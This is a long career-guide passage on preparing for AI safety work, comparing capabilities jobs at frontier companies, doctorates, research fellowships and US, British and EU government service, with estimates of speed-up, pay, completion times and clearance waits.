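The main disagreement was about how much it matters to lose time before AGI arrives. One opponent imagined a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it. If humanity has only five years between the arrival of AGI and disaster, it can do half the work in that time. The other half would have to be done before AGI arrives, which would take ten years, and capabilities work shortens the time available. A supporter thought that faster progress today reduces safety only slightly, and that having capable, concerned people in good positions when the critical period comes matters more.

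Faster AI progress now could make progress slower later. If AI companies hold back while the supply of chips keeps growing, someone could eventually use all those chips at once, leaving society less time to adapt. 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously, but a particular job could still be harmful even if the argument is correct.

The experts also disagreed about whether capabilities and safety are separate enough for the distinction to be useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models both easier to control and much better products. One supporter expected areas that people now call capabilities, such as getting models to cope with unfamiliar situations, to become essential to safety. One opponent argued that promising safety work often advances capabilities, but that capabilities work rarely advances safety,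 and then only by accident.

Several of the experts distinguished between junior and senior jobs, but not all drew the same conclusion. One thought that what a junior person learns probably does more good than her capabilities work does harm. The same expert thought that senior people who raise money or create excitement for a company speed up AI a lot and learn little they could use in safety. Another would support taking a job mainly to influence the company only if the job was very senior.

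Even the strongest opponents considered some machine learning jobs acceptable. One advised people to find a company that won't push the frontier, publish its advances or attract more people to the field. Many companies that apply existing AI would qualify, although successful products can still bring more investment into AI. Another expert told students not to worry, because the vast majority of student projects have little effect.

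### How much one hire speeds things up

The supporter who thought lost time mattered little also estimated how much one researcher speeds up progress. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase their number by about 1/6,000. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, each year of that person's work brings AGI forward by about an hour and a half.

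Everyone working on safety loses the same hour and a half, so if there are 3,000 of them, they lose half a person-year of work between them. One opponent thought that the best researchers account for a lot of progress by themselves, but gave no figure. If a researcher were ten times as productive as the average, the loss would be ten times as large. If she took the place of someone who would have done 90 per cent as much, it would be a tenth as large.

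| Safety work lost for each year of capabilities work | Company hires her as well as others | She replaces someone 90 per cent as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Average researcher | 0.5 person-years | 0.05 person-years |
| Ten times as productive | 5 person-years | 0.5 person-years |

In the earlier ten-year example, two years of preparation doubled someone's productivity, while two years in a safety job raised it by 20 per cent, so preparing gained her 4.4 years' worth of work. If her work is worth about as much as an average safety worker's, the losses from two years of capabilities work would equal between 0.1 and 10 of those years. The gain would still exceed the loss in every case except that of the very productive researcher whom the company hires in addition to everyone else.

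This assumes that she later works on safety. If she is an average researcher and an additional hire, and would do capabilities work for all ten years if she didn't return, she needs an 83 per cent chance of returning, up from 73 per cent. The result also depends on how much a safety job would have taught her. If it would have raised her productivity by 60 per cent, preparing puts her only 1.2 years ahead, and the harm from her capabilities work cancels most of that lead.

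The figure of 1/6,000 could be too low or too high. Most people at a conference aren't building frontier models, so someone on a small team that builds them may contribute a much larger share. But progress also depends on chips and money, so one more researcher may add less than her share of the workforce.

80,000 Hours is sceptical of the claim that someone else would do the job anyway. A company's job offer is some evidence that it expects the applicant to do better than the next candidate, and high pay and fast hiring suggest that it would hire both if it could. The next candidate, if turned down, may also join a rival and speed up AI development there. It is inconsistent for applicants to argue that they are easy to replace when their work does harm but not when they hope to do good.

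To measure the effect of one hire, we would need to know who the runner-up for the job was, what both people went on to do, and how much each sped up or delayed a particular advance. Outsiders rarely learn who the runner-up was, and even the company can't rerun a project without one of its engineers. The numbers in the table are therefore guesses at best.

The type of work may matter more than the number of people doing it. 80,000 Hours thought in 2024 that training larger models sped up progress most, and that adjusting finished models for particular uses sped it up less. Adjusting finished models looks less safe now that companies are hiring whole teams to build environments that teach models new abilities. An engineer who makes large training runs cheaper probably speeds up progress far more than one who fixes the company's billing system, but she also learns more that a safety team could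 use.

### Influence, pay and loyalty

Someone inside a frontier company can see unreleased models and hear about plans, but this information may be worth less than outsiders imagine. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck and Anders guess that it is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. If they are right, inside information is a weak reason to spend two years at a company, though the skills learned there would stay useful for longer.

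Insiders may also be able to make the company safer. *Ten people on the inside* considers a company that is in a hurry and doesn't take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously. It argues that technical research and planning should allow for cases where only about ten of the company's employees take that risk seriously. But a new hire outside the safety team is unlikely to have much influence. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that companies will probably keep the most sensitive information for senior staff and move known whistleblowers away from important research, and that evidence alarming to an insider may not convince the public. 80,000 Hours thinks influence over a company's culture can be a bonus but shouldn't be a big reason to take the job.

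The pay is a more dependable benefit. Fortune (2024) reported that experienced AI researchers and engineers had received pay packages as high as $10 million. A junior engineer will get far less, but she may still save enough in two years to cover several years of living expenses.

Much of the package is usually shares that she receives only if she stays. Suppose a company promises her $400,000 in shares over four years, a quarter each year. If she left for a nonprofit after two years, she would lose the remaining $200,000 as well as the difference in salary. She may also be unable to sell the shares she already has, so she should count only her cash as money to live on while she looks for a safety job.

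Shares can make regulators doubt her independence, and they can also make it harder for her to speak freely. Until May 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their equity. OpenAI stopped after a public outcry, but 80,000 Hours thinks a company could still pressure former staff in other ways.

Colleagues may affect an employee's views more than money does. One of the anonymous experts described someone who joins a frontier company to learn, befriends its researchers, comes to admire the models, and ends up thinking the risks are exaggerated, without hearing an argument that would have persuaded her at the start. Another had noticed that people at these companies tend to think making AI safe will be fairly easy. Some of them probably thought so before they joined, and others may have learned something outsiders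 don't know. But an employee whose views have changed can't easily tell whether she learned something or was swayed by her colleagues.

To guard against this, 80,000 Hours suggests keeping friends outside the company and staying financially ready to quit. The expert who told the story supported learning through capabilities work only for people who take such precautions. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Benjamin Todd also discussed the need to keep questioning one's motives at a frontier company.

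### Moving to a safety team

Most plans to use capabilities work as preparation depend on moving to safety afterwards. One of the experts thought that employees could often steer their work towards safety projects, and advised applicants to ask about safety teams before settling for a pure capabilities job. But 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people to try out for something else when they applied for roles aimed at reducing catastrophic risks.

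We can learn little from the best-known moves about how often such plans work. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, where Fortune said he would do basically the same job. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives two other examples of people who left OpenAI. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Leung's case suggests that working at a frontier company doesn't necessarily rule out a later job in government.

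All three were already working on safety, governance or policy when they changed employers, so none of them moved from capabilities to safety. People who leave in protest also attract more attention than an engineer who meant to change teams after two years and is still in her original job after five. To find out how well the plan works, we would have to follow everyone who joined a capabilities team intending to leave it, including those who stayed.

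There is also a little evidence of people moving out of safety work. Clay found that about 4.5 per cent of former safety fellows were at frontier companies but outside the companies' safety teams. Some may be preparing to return, and others may be doing useful work in security or policy, so the figure doesn't show how many have given up on safety.

What people learn in these jobs also depends on what the company is willing to train. If it pauses training after a safety incident, an engineer who joined to learn about large training runs may spend months on other work, while staff who can contain or monitor a model would probably have more to do. A pause could therefore make a security or monitoring job better preparation for safety work than a job on the training team. It would also reduce how much the training team speeds up AI while the pause lasts.

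### A job or a short course

Many of these skills take much less than two years to learn. Daniel Ziegler needed six weeks of study. In the 3 to 12 months that 80,000 Hours allows for a course or project, someone can learn to train small models, build an evaluation, and design an experiment with a proper comparison.

By the break-even formula, three months of preparation must bring a net gain of about 5 per cent on a five-year horizon, while two years must bring 67 per cent. A short course also doesn't speed up AI much and leaves no unvested shares to give up. But the engineer has to live on her savings unless the programme pays her, whereas a machine learning job would add to them.

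A machine learning job teaches some things that a course can't. A student with a few chips won't learn why a training run on thousands of them fails weeks after it starts, or how a team decides whether to stop it. Few courses last long enough for students to maintain a system that hundreds of colleagues rely on. Some safety jobs, particularly at frontier companies, need that experience, but many involve testing or studying models that others have already trained.

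The engineer could start with a short course and apply for safety jobs when she finishes. If employers keep rejecting her because she lacks experience with large systems, she will know which skill to look for in a job. She might be able to learn it with less risk of harm in a large firm's research group that doesn't work on frontier models. If she can only learn it at a frontier company, then before accepting an offer she should ask the company's safety team how many people have joined it from the team that wants to hire her, and how long they had to wait.

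## Doctorates and academic research as preparation

The engineer could also learn to do research at a university, where her projects would be unlikely to speed up AI much. A doctorate offers several years of supervised research, some freedom to choose the questions, and a credential that a few employers require, but it takes much longer than most of the other options.

### What a doctorate teaches and who needs one

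The main benefit of a doctorate is practice at setting and carrying out a research agenda, according to 80,000 Hours' 2023 career review *AI safety technical research*. That is most of a research lead's job, and the vast majority of research leads have doctorates. Research contributors, who mainly build and run experiments that someone else has chosen, often don't need a doctorate. At some large AI companies, the two jobs aren't clearly separated, and contributors can become leads.

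Adam Gleave, who finished a doctorate in AI at Berkeley in 2022, argued in March 2024 that more people entering AI safety should do one. His main reason was the feedback students get from supervisors. Testing an idea might take a student six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell her straight away that it won't work, and why. She can then practise judging ideas every week instead of twice a year. Testing an idea probably takes less time now than it did in 2024, because AI agents can do much of the coding. Gleave also accepted that doctorates do little to teach students to judge whether a result would matter for safety, so they have to learn that from people in the field.

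The number of research leads with doctorates is weaker evidence for the value of a doctorate than it looks, because good programmes admit people who were already likely to do well, and the standard advice used to be to get one. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, recommended a doctorate in machine learning because the safety field was most short of people with that training or equivalent experience. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a safety doctorate in Germany, argues that machine learning employers now care much more about whether an applicant can do good work. Its examples are the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, neither of whom has a graduate degree.

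Professorships and some research lead jobs still require a doctorate. In AI governance, a doctorate can add credibility. It is also fairly direct training for supervising other researchers. In late 2025, technical organisations told MATS that this was the skill they were shortest of.

### Time, completion and mental health

People who earned American doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of their doctoral programme, according to *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* from NCSES, the federal centre for science and engineering statistics. 80,000 Hours' guide gives more than seven years, but that counts from the start of graduate school and so includes any earlier master's degree.

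The closest official category to machine learning is computer science. NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* also gives a median of 5.7 years for the 1,772 people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024, whose median age was 30.4. Universities had waived some or all tuition for 87 per cent of them, so the main financial cost was probably the salary they could have earned elsewhere.

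Getting into a doctoral programme can also take time. 80,000 Hours thought in 2023 that an applicant to a top-20 machine learning programme would probably need something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Some people spend a year or two as research assistants to get the papers and references. Someone who did this for two years and then took the median time to complete a doctorate would finish almost eight years after starting as a research assistant.

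These medians leave out everyone who never finished. The PhD Completion Project, a 2007 study cited by 80,000 Hours, found that only 56 per cent of students in a range of science and humanities programmes had finished within ten years of enrolling. Some of the others finished later, and some left for something better. Daniel Ziegler, who went on leave from Stanford after two weeks and soon joined OpenAI, would count as a failure in figures like these. Given its age, the study doesn't show how many machine learning students finish now that AI companies give them more reasons to leave.

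Doctoral students often work alone for months before they find out whether a project has succeeded. A reviewer may then reject the paper, or another group may publish the same result first. In a 2018 survey, 41 per cent of graduate students had moderate to severe anxiety and 39 per cent had moderate to severe depression, compared with 6 per cent of the general public for each.

However, students chose whether to answer that survey, and unhappy students may have been more likely to respond. If 20 per cent of all students had depression and they were two and a half times as likely to respond as other students, about 38 per cent of respondents would have had depression. Even 20 per cent would be over three times the public's rate, so the problem is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. 80,000 Hours describes graduate school as a public health hazard comparable to all sexually transmitted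 infections combined. That calculation assumes that the survey's respondents are typical and attributes all their anxiety and depression to graduate school, including any they would have had in another job.

### The dispute over timelines

In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours argued that whether to do a doctorate doesn't depend much on AI timelines, even though it thought transformative AI could plausibly arrive by the end of the 2030s. It thought choosing the right path usually matters more than avoiding a delay, because some roles do far more good than others and people differ a lot in how well they suit research. Nobody knew when transformative AI would arrive, which lowered the expected harm of waiting. Doctoral students also do research during their studies, and people in their first jobs spend a lot of time learning too, so a doctorate is only partly a delay.

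*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) uses a public forecast that gave a 41 per cent chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later, and a 9 per cent chance that it already existed. If work after AGI is useless, a six-year delay leaves a career with 41/91, or 45 per cent, of its value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a little over twice as effective. This calculation leaves out the years of work she would lose even if AGI came later. Alex Lawsen, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, warned against taking the forecast at face value.

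One reader replied that even if timelines matter less than fit, shorter timelines should still mean that fewer people do doctorates. That seems right, because someone exceptionally suited to research might do one on almost any forecast, while someone only fairly well suited might decide against it if timelines look short.

In 2026, 80,000 Hours set a much higher bar for delay for people with five-year horizons. This seems to conflict with its 2023 review, although the organization still lists machine learning first among the graduate subjects to consider.

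The two positions are compatible if we count the work a student does during her doctorate. In the break-even formula, someone who is preparing contributes nothing. If her research is worth half as much as the work she would otherwise have done, she gives up only half as much, so she needs only half the gain from the doctorate. The table shows the net gain in later productivity that would justify five years of study.

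| Value of her research as a student, compared with a job | 7-year horizon | 10-year horizon | 20-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250% | 100% | 33% |
| Half | 125% | 50% | 17% |
| Nine tenths | 25% | 10% | 3% |

AI timelines make little difference to whether a doctorate is worth doing if the student does useful safety work during it, as 80,000 Hours argued in 2023. They can decide the question if the doctorate is only preparation for later safety work. A student who works on safety from her first year with a good supervisor could be close to the first case. Lawsen's examples of useful student work were Alex Turner's thesis and a paper that Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his doctorate. Someone who spends five years on cosmology, hoping to move into AI safety afterwards, is in the second case.

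Short timelines may also make academic research less useful while a student is doing it. If AGI arrives soon, it will probably come from something like today's largest models, and universities rarely have the chips to train those or access to their internals. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* describes academics showing that an idea works on models with about 7 billion parameters, then needing someone with more computing power to take it up. Work on interpretability, benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) is less affected.

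A student can also leave a doctorate early. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that people wrongly assume they have to finish, and that they should leave if a better opportunity comes along. Being able to leave makes starting less risky, though leaving is harder than it sounds because students worry about failing or letting people down. Before starting, the German student had decided to reconsider later and be ready to quit, and found that this made the decision easier.

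Someone who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 and takes the median time will finish in mid-2033. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 63 per cent chance that AI will match top human experts before then. Toby Ord's median forecast of 2038 would leave her about five years after finishing. On either forecast, she should accept a place only if she would be glad to have done the first two years even if she never finished.

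### Shorter routes into research

The table compares the main ways of learning to do research.

| Option | Usual length | What it teaches best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree | 1 to 2 years | Technical foundations | May include little research |
| Research fellowship | A few months to a year | How to do a first safety project | Mentoring ends early |
| Research engineer | No fixed end | Building and running experiments | Someone else often picks the questions |
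| Doctorate on another topic | 5 to 6 years | Choosing and finishing projects | Little safety work meanwhile |
| Doctorate on safety | 5 to 6 years | The same, on relevant questions | Good supervisors are hard to find |

A one- or two-year master's in a quantitative subject such as economics can open technical jobs that would otherwise be hard to enter, and 80,000 Hours thinks it can be even more attractive than a doctorate. Most machine learning master's degrees prepare people for industry, so 80,000 Hours recommends that people aiming at research look for a research-based one. The engineer can already program, and a year of living expenses during the degree would use up her $36,000 before she paid any fees.

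Nanda considered a master's in mathematics but chose internships instead. According to 80,000 Hours, he spent a year interning at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, DeepMind and a safety centre at Berkeley, then accepted an offer from Anthropic to work on interpretability. The internships let him compare several kinds of safety research in about the time a master's would have taken. Few newcomers could arrange three such placements, but even one fellowship would help someone find out whether they like research before committing to a five-year doctorate.

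Gleave thought that someone who wants to be an excellent contributor should join a strong team as an engineer, because she will learn to run experiments faster there than in a doctorate. She may get little practice at choosing which experiments to run if managers set the agenda. He suggested that even people who want a doctorate might work as engineers for a year or two first, as long as they can publish and get a good reference. He also suggested that they keep their spending low, since a student stipend will feel much smaller after an industry salary.

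A doctorate may still be the best option for someone safety employers keep turning down. Many mid-ranking and some better programmes are easier to get into than safety organisations, and a student visa and several years of stable funding can matter a lot to someone from abroad. The doctoral place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a job at a safety organisation would probably go to another person who cared about it.

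### Bilal Chughtai's two decisions

Bilal Chughtai had done well in mathematics and accepted a place on a cosmology doctorate mainly because he didn't know what else to do. He had written a long essay at Cambridge on looking for traces of gravitational waves from the early universe. He expected his doctorate to add very little to theories of how the universe expanded, even if it went well. COVID-19 had made other problems seem more urgent, he didn't want to be an academic cosmologist, and he couldn't see any jobs that the degree would open for him. He left after a week, anxious because everyone else seemed to have a plan.

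According to 80,000 Hours, Bilal Chughtai's route to Google DeepMind through a programming job and fellowships took less time than a doctorate would have. He also built an academic record along the way. ML Anthology lists nine publications under his name, including a 2025 conference paper on examining a model's internal activity to detect when it is being deceptive.

Several years after leaving cosmology, Chughtai applied for doctorates again, this time in machine learning. This was consistent with his earlier decision, because by then he knew that he liked research and had a subject he thought was urgent, so a doctorate could be useful in itself. His case is a good argument for waiting to start a doctorate until those things are clear. It is weaker evidence that others can reach DeepMind by the same route, since he began with an unusually strong mathematical education and 80,000 Hours chose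 to write about him because he had succeeded.

### Policy and social science degrees

80,000 Hours thinks people who already have a graduate degree or a lot of work experience usually need only several months of well-chosen reading and meeting people before they apply for AI policy fellowships and jobs, though they often believe they need a policy degree too. For someone with neither, graduate school is the most common way to spend a year or two preparing. Useful subjects include public policy, law, security studies, international relations and the study of China. The location can matter as much as the course, because a student at Georgetown can meet Washington officials during term more easily than a student at a better-ranked university elsewhere.

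A social science doctorate is a much larger commitment. The median time to finish is 6.0 years from the start of the programme and 8.8 from the start of graduate school, according to NCSES. The chances of a research career afterwards vary a lot by field. 80,000 Hours says that about 70 per cent of people with statistics doctorates can get research positions, compared with about 40 per cent in psychology. In philosophy, even students admitted to the top ten programmes have less than a 25 per cent chance of a permanent academic post.

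Economics leaves more options open, because economists can move into other social sciences and public policy more easily than people in those fields can move into economics. A less practical subject can still suit someone with an unusually good question. For example, the historian Thomas Moynihan investigated whether people have always believed the world was about to end. He found that most cultures expected the universe to last forever or its end to lead to something new, and that the idea of humans causing a final end is modern. This finding weakens a common reason for dismissing warnings about extinction.

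### Academics as independent voices

Academics can also criticize AI companies more freely than the companies' own researchers can. A professor with no shares in an AI company can tell a legislature that the company's safety tests are inadequate without risking her pay, and officials have less reason to suspect her motives. If timelines turn out to be long, a tenured academic could keep doing this for decades and train many students.

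But academics are also under pressure to win grants and publish. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that this pressure draws many of them into fashionable topics, and that most academic papers have no practical effect. A professor who studies frontier models may also depend on the companies that make them for access, and could hesitate to criticise a company that might withdraw it. Someone who wants a doctorate mainly for the independence should ask potential supervisors who pays for their group's research, who supplies its models, and whether either can delay a paper.

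## Government and national security service as preparation

Officials and legislative staff usually decide what happens after academics criticise AI companies, so working alongside them can be direct work as well as preparation. Someone who drafts testing rules for AI models reduces risk while learning how government works. A job processing grants in an unrelated department is mainly preparation.

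### What people learn in government

Suppose the software engineer joins an American agency and proposes that it test AI models before buying them. She could have learned to write the proposal by reading, but now she has to get every office with a stake in it to agree. A lawyer might say that the agency can't demand a company's test results. The budget office might have no money for the tests until the year after next. Another department might object that the tests would delay a system it needs. Any of them could stop the proposal without publishing a reason, so outsiders may never learn why it failed.

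Congress usually creates a programme in one law and funds it in another, so a testing programme can legally exist without money for staff. If a government engineer gets her test into a contract's requirements before companies bid, the winner has to pass it, but if she asks for it afterwards, the agency may have to renegotiate. Some evidence is also classified. An intelligence report on an attempt to steal a model's weights might change her mind about which rule matters most, but she couldn't tell a friend at a think tank why.

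Formal training covers only the basics. The TechCongress fellowship, which places technologists in Congress, starts with three weeks of orientation, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Fellows learn legislative procedure, which committees control what, and how to write memos and oversight letters, and they visit universities, companies and campaign groups. They then spend about three weeks finding an office to work in. TechCongress compares the fellowship to "a master's in Congress". It says fellows rarely pass legislation, and it judges success mainly by what they learn and whether they find out where they want to work next.

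### How a security clearance works

*Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that applicants for a US security clearance must be citizens and that an agency must sponsor them for a post that needs access to classified information. People therefore cannot get a clearance just to improve their CVs.

The security clearance process starts with a conditional job offer. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about her past, and the agency does an initial screening, after which it may let her begin some work. Investigators then check her answers and may interview her. An adjudicator decides whether she is eligible, using 13 guidelines that cover such things as foreign influence, money, drug use and how she has handled protected information. Very few things disqualify an applicant automatically, because adjudicators also consider how serious a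 problem was, how long ago it happened and whether she has changed. Leaving out a problem can hurt her chances more than the problem itself, so a safety researcher with collaborators in Beijing should report those contacts wherever the form asks about them.

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported in September 2026 that defence contractors' staff were waiting an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days. Many people start work much sooner. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), preliminary decisions between April and June took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 for moderate-risk ones. But these decisions don't necessarily give access to classified material.

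It is hard to tell whether waits for clearances are getting shorter. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that first Top Secret clearances took longer each year from 2022 to 2025. The Council's figures show investigations speeding up since then, but the number of open investigations rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 in the latest quarter, which could slow them again. The statistics may also be wrong. GAO checked 42 official figures on waiting times and found 36 inaccurate, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a job board for people with clearances.

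Employers value a clearance because it lets them skip this wait. According to the same post, moving someone already vetted between positions within the Department of War takes about a day, while a new Top Secret clearance took 205 days at the end of 2025. A contractor choosing between two equally good candidates could have the cleared one doing classified work nearly seven months sooner, but this wouldn't help a nonprofit that tests public models.

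The advantage doesn't last indefinitely. If the engineer moves to a job without classified work, her clearance becomes inactive, though she stays eligible "for a set period", as Walsh and colleagues put it. MyRoleTrack's *How Long Does a Security Clearance Take in 2026?* says that another agency will often accept a clearance granted in the last 24 months without a full new investigation. MyRoleTrack is a careers blog, so she should check the rule with her security office before she leaves. The government used to reinvestigate people in cleared jobs every few years. Since the end of June 2026 it has relied almost entirely on continuous vetting, which checks their records all the time. An unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new project, even while she keeps working on her current one.

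### American fellowships and jobs

80,000 Hours lists four usual ways into policy: a fellowship, a job with a politician, a post at a think tank, and a job in a government department. Fellowships are the easiest to compare because the programs publish their terms. The table uses Horizon's call for 2027 fellows, as reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026), and the 2026 stipends in TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*.

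| Fellowship | Usual experience | Length | Base pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior | Under 3 years, no doctorate | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Horizon, standard | At least 3 years, or a doctorate | 1 year, sometimes 2 | $130,000 |
| Horizon, senior | At least 12 years, with leadership | 1 year, sometimes 2 | $190,000 or more |
| TechCongress, early-career | 2 to 6 years | 10 to 11 months | $73,500 a year |
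| TechCongress, mid-career | At least 8 years | 12 to 13 months | $96,720 a year |

Horizon places people in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks, though junior fellows can only go to think tanks. It doesn't require policy experience. It wants applicants to know their technology well, and accepts serious self-study as evidence. Applicants take a short paid work test.

TechCongress accepts US citizens and people eligible for DACA, which protects some immigrants who arrived as children. Graduate study counts towards its experience requirement, but internships don't. Its first reviewers don't see applicants' names, which should help people without connections. The fellowship doesn't require a security clearance, though committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to take a fellow without one.

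The wait to start one of these fellowships can be longer than the fellowship itself. Both had closed applications for 2027 by October 2026. TechCongress will next accept applications in summer 2027 for fellowships that start in January 2028, so someone who decided to apply in October 2026 would wait 15 months to start. She could keep her job in the meantime, but if she had five years to make an impact, a quarter of that time would pass before she reached Congress. She should also apply directly to congressional offices and think tanks.

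Federal employees can also work in Congress for about seven months through the Government Affairs Institute's *Capitol Hill Fellowship Program*. They need at least two years' service and a fairly senior grade, GS-13 or its military equivalent. Some agencies start choosing candidates ten months ahead.

### Where the fellows went

Horizon says that over 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. TechCongress says that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks and other civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs more focused on policy. These figures are hard to compare, because TechCongress could claim nearly all its fellows if it counted all three groups as working in policy. By the stricter measure of full-time congressional employment, its figure was 24 per cent by June 2025 (30 of the 123 fellows it had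 placed in Congress).

These are the programmes' own figures and, as with research fellowships, some of the alumni would have found such jobs anyway. The figures also don't show how many alumni work on AI. It is too early to know how many of Horizon's alumni will still be in policy after ten years, because it has only placed fellows since 2022 (just over 80, plus 35 more in 2026, according to its *Senior Program Associate* advertisement).

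### Rashida Polk and Elena

Before Rashida Polk became a Horizon fellow, she nursed critically ill patients during the pandemic and took a nursing job in Sudan. 80,000 Hours' *Rashida Polk* describes the difficulties of her move more fully than the short version of her story in the career guide. She gave up her seniority, took a financial risk, and found that many of her nursing skills didn't transfer. An adviser at 80,000 Hours introduced her to people in the field. She worked on two hearings in the summer of 2024 on the staff of the Senate homeland security committee, and supported investigations into supply chains and the manufacture of protective equipment.

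Elena, the student who slept on a friend's couch in Washington, started even faster. Before she reached the White House at 21, she had helped direct tens of millions of dollars to a stockpile of protective equipment for key government workers.

Both stories show that a newcomer can do important work quickly, but neither helps much with estimating the odds. Suppose 400 students copy Elena's trip, 20 get internships, and one is working at the White House two years later. A careers guide will include that one student's true story, but readers can't tell from it that 380 others got no internship. Polk's profile ends with an invitation to apply for the advice she received, so 80,000 Hours had a reason to choose someone for whom the advice worked.

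The details of their success may not carry over to AI either. Both worked on pandemics, and Polk had been interested in them since 2009. A nurse's intensive care experience was also useful to a committee investigating COVID-19. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably someone who has tested models or protected their weights.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the civil service's Fast Stream takes graduates and moves them through several posts over a few years. It leads to a permanent career, so it suits someone who wants to learn how departments work and doesn't need to start on AI. The AI Security Institute hires researchers and engineers directly for their technical skills, and can pay them an allowance on top of ordinary civil service salaries. Security clearance can be an obstacle for people who moved to Britain recently, because applicants for the usual level of access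 to secret material normally need about five years' residence.

In Brussels, the European Commission's AI Office oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Its staff normally have to be citizens of an EU country, and many of its specialist posts are temporary, with contracts of up to six years. The Commission also runs a paid five-month traineeship for graduates. A trainee could find out whether she likes the work without a long commitment, though she may not get a place in the AI Office.

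These routes are harder to compare by where people end up, because most people who join a civil service plan to stay, while fellowships are designed for people to leave after a year or two. Someone who expects to move to a nonprofit should ask a few former officials what they did next.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Joining an American federal agency became a much riskier first career step in 2025. President Trump froze civilian hiring in January, and in February he ordered agencies to plan to hire no more than one person for every four who left, with some exceptions. He also ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought people with graduate degrees into agencies since the 1970s. The administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees, who were the easiest to remove, whatever their skills. Most were in their first year or two in a post, and courts later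 ordered agencies to take some of them back.

Some routes have opened since. In December 2025 the federal personnel office announced the US Tech Force, meant to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Horizon added its senior level and an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which is for people who already have government or policy experience and places them in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Horizon also runs a part-time, remote Career Accelerator. According to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), the program is partly for mid-career people who need money and connections to get through a 3-to-12-month change of field. ClearanceJobs reports that demand for first-time vetting has been high since February 2026, which suggests that some national security employers are hiring again.

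Governments have also changed the bodies that test AI. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People who could test models for dangerous abilities remained useful after these changes, but those who mainly knew the Biden administration's AI policy had less to offer once it left office in January 2025.

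### What service can cost

Promotion can be slow because federal rules have traditionally required a year at each grade. Someone who joins at GS-9, a common starting grade for people with a master's degree, would need at least three years to reach GS-13. Political offices promote faster, but a staffer can lose her job when her boss loses an election.

Public servants also find it harder to show what they have done. A good memo may go out under a minister's name, and classified work may never be released. Clearance holders sign a nondisclosure agreement, and some agencies keep reviewing what former staff write for the rest of their lives. The engineer could publish an evaluation before she joins and, once there, keep in touch with a supervisor who can describe her work in general terms.

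TechCongress requires fellows to declare that they have no conflict of interest, and it looks at the finances of their partners and dependants as well. An engineer with stock in an AI company may have to sell it or stay out of the decisions she joined government to influence.

Former officials face limits on their next job. In the United States, they can never represent an outside employer before the government on a specific case, such as a contract, if they personally did substantial work on it in office. Senior officials also face a cooling-off period. Britain's senior civil servants may need approval for an outside job for up to two years after leaving. These rules rarely stop someone from doing safety research, but they could be awkward for someone who negotiated an agreement with an AI company and then wants to run its government relations.

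Association with one party is harder to plan for. A political appointee normally leaves with the president who chose her, and the next administration may distrust her. A career official can stay, but the new administration may move her to other work if she was the public face of a policy it dislikes. Polk's committee post probably carried less of this risk, because she supported investigations by both parties.

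A fellowship can associate a fellow with its funder. FeedBagel's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a summary of a Politico investigation, describes Horizon fellows, funded by the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, on the staff of several senators who were shaping AI law. One fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that this network was drawing attention away from bias, privacy and lost jobs, and that its priorities suited the big AI companies. Even a fellow who holds none of the views that critics attribute to her funder should expect colleagues to ask who pays her.

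### Generalist officials and technical specialists

Many civil services move their staff between unrelated subjects, on the theory that a good administrator can run anything. In *Specialization and Career Dynamics*, Ferguson and Hasan (2013) used the job histories of officers in the Indian Administrative Service, India's elite civil service, and found that specialising helped them get promoted.

Such a comparison is usually hard to trust, because abler people may choose to specialise and unsuccessful ones may quit. In Social Science Space's *To Succeed, Should You Specialize?* (2013), Ferguson and Hasan explain that the service's structure largely removes both problems. Its officers are similar in ability, and they don't select themselves into or out of the data as people in an open job market do. The records also list the skills that officers gained in each job and the skills that each job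 required. This helps to distinguish whether a specialist might get ahead because she has learned more or because her record is easier for superiors to read.

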